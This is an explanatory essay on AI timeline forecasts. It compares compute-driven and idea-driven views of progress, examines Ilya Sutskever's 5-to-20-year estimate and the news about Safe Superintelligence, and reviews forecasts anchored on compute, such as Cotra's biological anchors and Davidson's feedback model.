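# AI Timelines When Progress Depends on New Ideas Rather Than Computing Power

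## What an AI timeline predicts and what it can be based on

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing most paid work at least as well as people. Some forecasters survey AI researchers or pool the guesses of skilled amateurs. Some estimate how much computation the milestone needs and when a company could afford it. Others extend a trend in test results, or argue from what present systems seem to lack. The forecast dates have changed a great deal in a few years. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND.

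All these approaches assume something about what makes AI improve. The two main candidates are more computing power and better ideas, and weighing them requires knowing roughly how developers build current systems.

### Training a language model

Most current forecasts concern large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training, the search for good values of those numbers, has two main stages.

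In pre-training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next "token", which may be a fragment of a word). An automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the process as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, since anything that predicts text well can also store it in less space. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Researchers judge how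 well pre-training went by the model's average prediction error, called its loss.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings of the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, and points out that pre-training loss does not measure these gains. Developers have also used it to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps and so use more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. Once training ends, the model's numerical parameters normally stay fixed until the developer issues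 an update, however many people use the model.

### Compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

"Compute" means both the arithmetic needed to train or run a model and the hardware that performs it. Researchers measure the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the compute behind the biggest models had been growing about fivefold a year, as Bengio and colleagues report. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, and each doubling removes roughly the same fraction of the model's error. These observed patterns, known as scaling laws, have held while models grew a millionfold, but they could fail beyond the range that anyone has tried. They also predict only loss, a measure of a model's error, and not how useful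 the model will be. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

The other way to get a better model is algorithmic progress, which means improving methods to make better use of the same hardware. Researchers measure it by how much less compute a given result requires. For example, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

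How fast methods improve is much less certain than how fast hardware grows. A 2024 study of language models estimated that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, but it could not rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) placed scores from many different tests on a single scale to compare models from different years. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the same capability needs about six times less training compute each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a much larger yearly saving of 16- to 60-fold between 2023 and 2025. That figure measures catching up, where a later model matches a level that an earlier one had reached. Catching up may be easier than leading,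 since a developer can train a small model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one.

Effective compute is the product of the two inputs. If a company trains its next model with 3 times as much hardware and its methods have become twice as efficient, effective compute is 3 × 2 = 6 times the old amount. The new model should do about as well as one trained by the old methods on 6 times the hardware.

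Because the factors multiply, their contributions can be compared on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether it comes from chips or methods. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, methods account for about 41% of the growth in effective compute. At sixfold they account for 53%, and at the rates in the MIRI analysis for 63% to 72%. Whether hardware or methods contribute more therefore depends on how fast methods improve, which nobody has firmly established. Recent opinion leans toward methods. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of the total to algorithmic progress, and Kaplan holds that it has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

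Much of what counts as algorithmic progress may be the collecting and filtering of text, which is closer to steady labor than to discovery. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of the public model designs and text collections for each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a ten-millionth of what the largest commercial runs use, and covered only pre-training, so the split could be quite different at the frontier.

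### Which input is scarce

Progress is compute-bound when its pace depends on how much computation people can buy and use. Washing up after a wedding is similar, because everybody knows how to do it and a second sink roughly halves the time. Progress is insight-bound when its pace depends on new ideas, as with the last clue of a crossword. A second pencil doesn't help the solver, who can't tell whether the answer will come in a minute or tomorrow.

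AI research rarely depends on ideas alone or computing power alone. The transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, was a new idea that displaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so the idea helped people with a great deal of hardware far more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that switches on only part of the network for each input. It might save only about 10% at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but make training 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A laboratory that could test the idea only at the smaller scale could end up discarding it.

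Hardware also helps produce ideas, since researchers have to run experiments to find out which of their ideas work. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, according to Bengio and colleagues. In the forecasting model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so a hardware slowdown would slow that progress too.

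The main disagreement is over whether chips or ideas are in short supply, since almost nobody claims that AI needs only one of them. If useful ideas appear at a fairly steady rate wherever researchers and hardware are plentiful, a forecaster can treat them as part of the trend and track hardware. But if one particular idea is missing, more hardware will improve present systems without bringing the milestone any closer. Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether present designs will suffice "arguably the central disagreement" in the field.

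Effective compute cannot settle that question, because it compares how much compute two methods need to reach the same result. If the old method would never reach the result with any amount of compute, there is no ratio to calculate, and the new idea's contribution cannot be expressed as a gain in effective compute. Much forecasting and planning assumes that this case will not arise, or at least not abruptly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), for instance, bases Google DeepMind's safety plans on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability should not leap as long as compute and research effort grow gradually. The paper gives reasons for this assumption, chiefly that AI progress has looked like this so far, but the discovery of a missing idea could break the pattern.

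### The milestones

Two people who argue about when "it" will happen often have different events in mind. Five milestones recur in the literature.

| Milestone | What a system must do | What the definition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like learner | Learn new skills as well as a person does and, as a result, become superhuman | How the system learns |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | In the common version, perform most economically valuable work at or above human level | Breadth of ability |
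| Transformative AI | Change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Effect on society |
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a project that is trying to build AGI | Skill at one job |
| Superintelligence | Lead the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which they lead the median professional | Distance above people |

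The last two come from the forecasting model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which mostly avoids the term AGI because people use it so differently. For example, Shah and colleagues plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is well above ordinary competence at most jobs. Sarma and colleagues describe another definition, which takes a well-educated adult as the standard and borrows from psychological testing to score ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weak spots.

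The choice of milestone can shift a predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labor. The survey put the two questions to different, randomly chosen groups. Part of the 69-year gap makes sense, because automating all labor requires somebody to deploy the machines, and deployment has its own obstacles. Factories in the United States began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it visibly changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Part of the gap between the survey's medians probably also reflects loose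 thinking, since rewording a question about a single milestone can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

An AI could reach one of these milestones without reaching another. A human-like learner could start out knowing less than today's chatbots, because it is defined by how well it learns. An automated coder might never learn as people do. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model above, thinks it plausible that much larger versions of present systems could automate nearly all AI research without matching human learning. A forecast of automated coders by 2030 is therefore compatible with a forecast of human-like learners in the 2040s, and deriving one date from the other would require a theory of how the two abilities relate.

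### Reading the dates

A full timeline spreads probability over many possible arrival dates for a milestone. Forecasters usually report three of these dates: the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. They think the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by the first date, a 50% chance by the second and a 90% chance by the third. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles is an 80% interval.

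Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, gave such a forecast for the automated coder at the end of 2025, with a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085. The 10th percentile is 5 years before the median, and the 90th is more than 50 years after it. Forecasts are often lopsided in this way because a milestone that hasn't been reached can't arrive before today but can be delayed indefinitely. Quoting only the median of 2032 leaves out most of the forecast. Kokotajlo's own median for the same milestone was 2030, a difference of two years that is very small compared with Lifland's spread. A forecaster who sees a 15% chance that the milestone never comes can't give a 90th percentile at all, because the chance of it arriving by any given date is at most 85%.

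A range is harder to interpret when it comes without a probability. In November 2025, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a human-like learner was "like 5 to 20" years away, but he didn't say how likely that range was. The numbers could be the 10th and 90th percentiles, which would mean a 10% chance of waiting longer than 20 years. They could also be the bounds of the middle half of his distribution, which would make that chance 25%, or the earliest and latest dates he considers possible, which would make it zero.

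The relative difference grows for longer waits. As an illustration, if the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a wait of more than twice the median is as likely as one of less than half the median. The median is then 10 years whether the range covers the middle 80% or the middle 50%, but the chance of waiting more than 40 years is about 0.5% in the first case and about 9% in the second.

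## Sutskever's estimate and the view that an idea is missing

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in 2012 began the current era of AI, and later worked on the GPT models as co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI. He left in May 2024 and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which plans to build only one product, a safe superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview of November 25, 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when to expect a system that could "learn as well as a human and subsequently, as a result, become superhuman." Sutskever replied, "I think like 5 to 20." When Patel asked whether he meant years, he said "Mhm." They then discussed what a stall at rival companies might look like and did not return to the estimate.

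Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years runs from late November 2030 to late November 2045 if counted from the day of the interview. He gave no probability for it, described no model behind it, and did not explain why he chose 5 and 20. It is also unclear whether he had fixed dates in mind. If he did, the range begins a little under four years from December 2026. If he would still say 5 to 20 years today, both dates have moved a year later, and the forecast can never turn out wrong if they keep moving this way.

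Sutskever thinks the phrase "artificial general intelligence" caught on as a response to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs. He thinks pre-training then shaped what people took generality to mean, because more pre-training made a model better at nearly everything at once. By that standard a human is not an AGI, since a person lacks most knowledge and learns what a job requires. Sutskever imagines building something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows rather little and goes off to learn programming or medicine. His estimate of 5 to 20 years is for building that learner, which would take further time to become an expert programmer or doctor. The extra wait might be short because, as Patel remarked, copies of one system could learn different jobs at the same time and combine what they learn, which people cannot do.

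### Why he thinks an idea is missing

The argument starts from generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. Sutskever holds that models generalize "dramatically worse than people." In his everyday example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant apologizes, removes the bug and introduces another. When the programmer points out the second bug, it apologizes again and brings back the first. Yet the same model may do very well on difficult programming tests. Sutskever compares it to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. A classmate practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the classmate to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so.

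Patel distinguished between two complaints, that models need far more data than people to learn the same thing (poor sample efficiency) and that they are harder to teach. A senior researcher can show a junior one some code and talk through a problem, whereas a model needs a carefully prepared series of tasks whose answers a program can check.

Sutskever also offered a more mundane explanation for part of the gap. Developers choose the tasks used in reinforcement learning, and he suspects they base those choices on the benchmarks where they want the next model to do well. Scores would then overstate usefulness even if the underlying learner were fairly good. One remedy Patel mentioned is to train on a wider range of tasks, and another is to find a method that makes practice on one task improve performance on others. The timeline depends heavily on how much of the gap each remedy could close,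 because a company can add tasks with money and labor, but a better way of generalizing requires a new idea.

Poor generalization does not by itself imply that a principle is missing. People might learn quickly only because evolution has built useful knowledge into the brain. Sutskever accepts this for seeing, hearing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in about 10 hours, but the vision needed for driving develops much earlier. Sutskever remembers recognizing cars well enough to drive at the age of five, despite the little data a child gets while mostly at home. But mathematics and programming did not exist for nearly all of human evolution, so natural selection cannot have prepared anybody for them in particular, and yet people learn them reliably. Sutskever infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period."

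The inference is good as far as it goes, since nobody inherits a talent that evolved for calculus, but it doesn't show that the human way of learning is simple. Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection could have produced general learning machinery with many interlocking parts, and people may do mathematics with older faculties for space, quantity and language. Sutskever said only that the source of human learning was "probably not so much a complicated prior" (a prior is what a learner assumes before seeing any data). His leaning toward a single, fundamental principle fits his taste in research, which he describes as a search for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. If he is right that the principle is simple, one researcher could stumble on it next year, whereas an intricate mechanism might take decades of neuroscience to work out.

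Sutskever did openly discuss one ingredient, the value function. When a model works on a long problem in reinforcement learning, the usual procedure is to grade the final answer and apply that grade to every step, so the model learns nothing until the end. A value function estimates partway through how well the attempt is going. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. Sutskever suspects that emotions do something similar for people. He recalled reading about a patient who lost all emotion through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose a pair of socks.

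Sutskever is looking for a principle that would let a system generalize as people do, and he does not expect present methods to achieve this by running longer. Value functions are not that principle. He said that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly, so a value function would be ordinary algorithmic progress.

Sutskever told Patel that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out," but this is the least argued part of his case, and he offered no measurements to support it. He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Companies loved scaling because a bigger pre-training run was a low-risk way to get a better model, but the supply of text is finite. Companies then put their compute into reinforcement learning, which by his account uses a lot of computation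 for relatively little learning. He grants that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but doubts that it would transform everything.

Critics can test Sutskever's claim about a hundredfold increase. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, it will grow by a factor of 100 in a little under three years. That would be before the end of 2028, two years before Sutskever's window opens. People may still disagree about the result, because a stall as he describes it allows models to keep improving and companies to earn enormous revenue, so higher test scores or sales wouldn't refute him.

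Sutskever is optimistic because people already learn in the way he wants machines to learn, which he takes as proof that it is possible. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how long it will take. People could always see from birds that heavy bodies can fly, but the first powered airplane did not take off until 1903.

Sutskever added the caveat that perhaps "human neurons do more compute than we think." If a neuron does much more arithmetic than the usual simplified picture allows, and if the extra arithmetic matters for learning, a human-like learner would need more hardware as well as the right idea. He said only that things "might be more difficult" in that case, but the date of his milestone would then depend partly on computing power.

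Otherwise he thinks today's hardware is mostly sufficient to make the discovery. By his account, researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly, whereas now the computers are large and there are "more companies than ideas." He pointed out that AlexNet needed two graphics processors and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 processors from 2017, equal to perhaps two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at increasingly large scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small group could therefore have the right idea, and even good evidence for it, some time before anybody could be confident that it would work in a very large system.

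Patel also asked how SSI could compete, given public estimates that OpenAI alone spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. SSI had raised $3 billion in total by then. Sutskever answered that the larger companies spread their research over many projects and product features, and that they need most of their hardware to serve customers. He said SSI had enough to convince itself and others that its approach was correct. His answer is plausible if SSI is testing a single well-chosen idea. It is weaker if SSI has to choose among 50 ideas, the case Patel put to him, because it would also have to pay for testing the 49 that fail.

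### No public grounds for 5 or for 20

Even if Sutskever is right that models generalize badly, that people have a better method, that present techniques will stop producing gains, and that a machine could use the better method, it follows only that somebody may build a human-like learner one day. None of these claims includes a rate of progress, so they fit a wait of 2 years or 60 about as well as a wait of 5 to 20. This is the main objection to treating the range as a forecast, because the argument gives readers no way to check the 5 or the 20.

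Sutskever could hardly have supplied the evidence without giving away the idea. He told Patel that he had many opinions about the missing principle, but that it was one of the machine-learning ideas companies no longer discuss freely. The secrecy makes commercial sense, but because of it outsiders cannot tell whether a researcher has most of the answer or only a hunch. SSI also raised its money on the premise that its much bigger rivals lack something.

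The best reply is that Sutskever knows things outsiders do not. He has seen which of his ideas survived their first experiments, and he was present at several earlier advances, from AlexNet to the research behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. On this view, the range is an experienced practitioner's judgment, like a surgeon's estimate of recovery time, and one can take it seriously without seeing the calculation. The claim is also modest, since he gave a range of 5 to 20 years when a founder with something to sell might have been tempted to say three. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that SSI might change its plans if timelines turned out to be long, "which they might." He described the company's ideas as promising ones he wanted to investigate and said that progress over the previous year had been "quite good," but he did not claim to know that the ideas were correct.

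The comparison with a surgeon has a weakness because surgeons have watched many patients recover, while no one has watched several human-like learners arrive. Sutskever has a record of having ideas, which is a different skill from predicting when one will come. He also told Patel that a researcher needs a "top-down belief" about how things must be, because experiments sometimes fail only because of a bug and somebody has to decide whether to keep going. Such a belief helps researchers make discoveries by keeping them going after misleading failures, but it is a hazard in forecasting because it will also keep them going after genuine ones.

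So the range deserves some weight as expert opinion, mostly as evidence against very early and very late dates. Sutskever is well informed and works on the problem full-time, and he did not expect to solve it by 2028 or for it to take until 2060. How much probability to put between his two numbers depends on how predictable such waits are in general, which we can't determine from the interview.

### What Safe Superintelligence has shown since

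On July 27, 2026, SSI and NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that NVIDIA had invested in SSI and would supply it with systems from its next-generation Vera Rubin platform (NVIDIA, 2026). The systems would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up ..."

This fits the sequence he had outlined to Patel, in which SSI would first use modest hardware to convince itself that an idea works, and only then need more. If SSI has now passed the first step, a date near the early end of his range is somewhat more likely. SSI would already have an idea that works on small systems and would be waiting to learn whether it also works on large ones, as the transformer did and many promising methods do not. But "worthy of scaling up" means only that the idea deserves a test, and the announcement gives no results, method or date.

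NVIDIA's decision to invest is a little more informative because it followed what the company calls "rare access" to SSI's research, and its staff can presumably recognize a weak idea. But NVIDIA also sells chips. In *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), the Israeli business newspaper Globes puts the investment at about $5 billion and expects SSI to pay it back by buying NVIDIA's processors. On those terms, NVIDIA could have reason to invest even if it considered the research merely promising.

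Rumors about SSI's first model followed in the summer of 2026. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch the model in August. On August 25 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also backs SSI, said he had been given access to a new model and called it the most important release of the year. He did not name the developer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that the AI commentator Andrew Curran said the same day that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Curran described this as unverified hearsay.

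The newspaper Globes went further, citing unnamed experts to report that SSI had apparently found a way to update a model's weights, its internal numbers, while the model reads a document. Current models normally keep new information only in a temporary store that empties when the conversation ends, so such a method would directly address the weakness that Sutskever and others complain of. The evidence was Baker's remark, the unnamed experts, and a Toronto researcher's social media post about a model from a company the post did not name.

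August passed without a launch. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), as of November 26, 2026, SSI had released no model, paper, product or public demonstration in the 29 months since its founding. The updates on its website concern funding, leadership and computing deals. There is therefore no public result to show whether Sutskever's idea works or has anything to do with what the rumors described.

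SSI's silence is weak evidence of how its research is going, because a company that planned to release nothing before superintelligence would be equally quiet whether the work was going well or badly. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts the chance of any release or announcement during 2026 at 3%, down from 38% in August. The single most likely outcome, at 40%, is that SSI publishes nothing through the end of 2028. The forecast date for SSI to reach a frontier-class model, possibly without showing it to the public, is around June 2030. That date is an estimate of when SSI will catch up with the leading companies, and a frontier-class model need not be a human-like learner. Part of the forecast's support is also weaker than it looks, because FutureSearch treats Sutskever's greater openness to early releases as news from July 2026, although the interview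 in which he expressed it had appeared eight months earlier.

### Others who expect a missing idea, and their dates

Many prominent researchers share Sutskever's view that something is missing. Their dates are all over the place.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Big Technology, a technology newsletter, that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. He suggested continual learning, better memory and more efficient context windows (the material a model can take into account at one time). In April 2026, according to The AI Corner, he again spoke of one or two missing things but could not imagine present methods being a dead end. He wants to add to these methods, while Sutskever expects them to stop producing progress.

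Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI moved closer during the year. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻, he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, narrowed this to three to five years in June, and told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that it was two to three years away. That shifted his range from between mid-2029 and mid-2031 to between late 2028 and late 2029, making the earliest date about eight months sooner and the latest about twenty months sooner. The shift may have been less steady than this suggests, since Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* notes that other outlets quote different figures from earlier in the year.

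It is harder to establish why Hassabis changed his view. 澎湃新闻 points to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which claims more than twice the accuracy of its predecessor system on the hardest problems of how drugs bind to proteins. That is an advance in biology and has little to do with whether a general system can keep learning after its release. The same outlet reports that he named compute as the biggest bottleneck in April. This is compatible with thinking that an idea is missing, since the search for one also uses chips.

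Hassabis's window closes about a year before Sutskever's opens, even though Hassabis's definition of AGI is demanding. It requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes testing for it by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Sutskever's eager 15-year-old could fail that test for quite some time.

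Other researchers have given later dates or have said only when the milestone will not arrive. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that useful AI agents still lacked continual learning, among other abilities, and that solving these problems would take about a decade. He presented this estimate as an intuition from about 15 years in the field. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and long the chief AI scientist at Meta, wants systems that model the physical world, remember, reason and plan. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade."

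Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the missing element is learning from experience in pursuit of goals. In a 2015 talk he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never come. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, would combine neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not manage most of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects AGI to come from a brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and he thinks the step from there to superintelligence could be short.

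| Who | What is missing | Date given | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | One or two breakthroughs, such as continual learning and memory | AGI in 2 to 3 years (late 2028 to late 2029) | October 2026 | Personal judgment |
| Patel | Basic abilities to learn | Superintelligence by 2030 | November 2026 | AI systems will speed up AI research |
| LeCun | Models of the physical world, memory, reasoning, planning | Human-level AI in several years or a decade (up to about 2034) | October 2024 | Personal judgment of the research needed |
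| Karpathy | Continual learning and other abilities | Working agents in about a decade (about 2035) | October 2025 | Experience of how long such problems take |
| Sutskever | A principle of reliable generalization | Human-like learner in 5 to 20 years (late 2030 to late 2045) | November 2025 | None made public |
| Sutton | Learning from experience in pursuit of goals | Human-level AI: 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | 2015 | Personal estimate |
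| Marcus | Explicit symbols and models of the world | No success on most of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | A wager, which sets no latest date |
| Byrnes | A learning algorithm like the brain's | Left open by the argument | June 2025 | Neuroscience |

The entries vary in age, and Sutton's probabilities are more than a decade old. Even a statement from 2024 or 2025 may be out of date. Between June and October 2026, Hassabis moved the latest date in his forecast well over a year earlier. The milestones also differ, from useful agents to superintelligence. But the spread is too wide for age and wording to explain all of it. Hassabis and Karpathy both complain that models don't keep learning, yet Hassabis's latest date is about six years earlier than Karpathy's.

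People disagree partly about how much is missing. Someone who expects to add a memory system to a working model will tend to give an earlier date than someone who expects to replace the way the model learns. But a larger change doesn't always take longer. Somebody might think of a fundamental principle in an afternoon, while an addition that looks modest can take several hundred engineers years. Continual learning could turn out to be either kind of problem.

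People also disagree about who will search for the missing idea. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion from November 24, Patel (2026) says he now expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI systems will take over much of the work of improving AI. He also recalls having argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He has not taken this back, and he calls it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. He still agrees with Sutskever about what is missing, but he expects something more powerful than a human-like learner by about late 2030, when the range Sutskever gave him a year earlier begins.

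## Forecasts anchored on computing power

Sutskever gave no calculation for his 5 to 20 years, whereas a compute-anchored forecast consists of little else. The forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train a system that reaches the milestone, projects the growth of effective compute, and reads off the year in which the largest training run will be big enough. If the milestone needs R operations, today's largest run uses C, and effective compute multiplies by g each year, then

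years to wait = log(R ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute is three years away if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about ten years away if it doubles each year. Forecasters can estimate the growth rate from chip prices, company budgets and past gains in efficiency. The amount of compute required is much harder to estimate, because nobody has yet trained a system that reaches the milestone. Most forecasters have based their estimates of it on the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence.

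### From running a brain to training one

The roboticist Hans Moravec studied the retina, the part of the brain whose processing scientists understood best, and estimated that a whole brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 2,000 times higher, at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, and he expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023.

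*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says this approach has a surprisingly good record, because around the year 2000 both Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted AGI for the late 2020s. Those dates look better now than most people would have guessed then. Moravec's hardware forecast was accurate to within two years, but human-level AI did not follow, and in 1999 he moved his date for it to 2040.

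Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the number of operations needed to train a brain, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the number needed to run one. Her 2020 report estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* (2022) describes her six "biological anchors", which are six estimates of how much computation it took to produce a human mind.

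| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain-sized model with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
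| Neural network, long horizon | The brain-sized model with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

The "horizon" is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. One second of text is enough to check a prediction of the next word, but it may take months to find out whether a research plan is good. Since each training example has to be that long, a horizon a thousand times longer requires about a thousand times as much compute. Cotra considered the length of the horizon the largest uncertainty in her report.

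Cotra then estimated what developers could afford. She projected that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, her estimates gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and about a 78% chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

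Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) points out that the report's result would influence grants by Open Philanthropy, which had some $20 billion and probably most of the money in the field.

### Letting AI speed up the research

Cotra's method treats AI as a product of research but doesn't account for AI contributing to that research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also from Open Philanthropy, includes this feedback. It divides research on software and chips into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. That speeds up research, which raises effective compute again. The forecast depends heavily on the gap between an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and one that can do all of them. If the gap is small, AI progresses quickly from one to the other. Including the feedback moved the median forecast about ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043 by one account, though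 others give Davidson's original date as 2040.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects the same kind of loop to a model of the whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, which automates work and raises output, and part of the output becomes new investment. By default, AI can do a tenth of all tasks until effective compute reaches about 10<sup>30.5</sup> FLOP. Each tenfold increase after that adds roughly 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 10<sup>36.5</sup> FLOP. With the model's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034.

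The 10<sup>36.5</sup> comes from Cotra's report, and Davidson's median requirement was similar, at 10<sup>36</sup>. So although the later models cover economics and research in much more detail, their estimates of what AGI requires still rest on her anchors. Sarma and colleagues object that the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated", and that neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's has had a systematic independent replication.

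### How the growth forecasts scored

In 2025, John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with five years of data, using figures from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander discussed the comparison in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the forecasts, effective compute grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but in Epoch's figures it grew by a factor of 10.7. Physical compute accounted for a factor of 3.6 (the match with the forecast total is a coincidence) and better methods for a factor of 3.0. Cotra had assumed that methods would improve by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, which explains roughly three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from longer training runs, which were left out of the forecasts.

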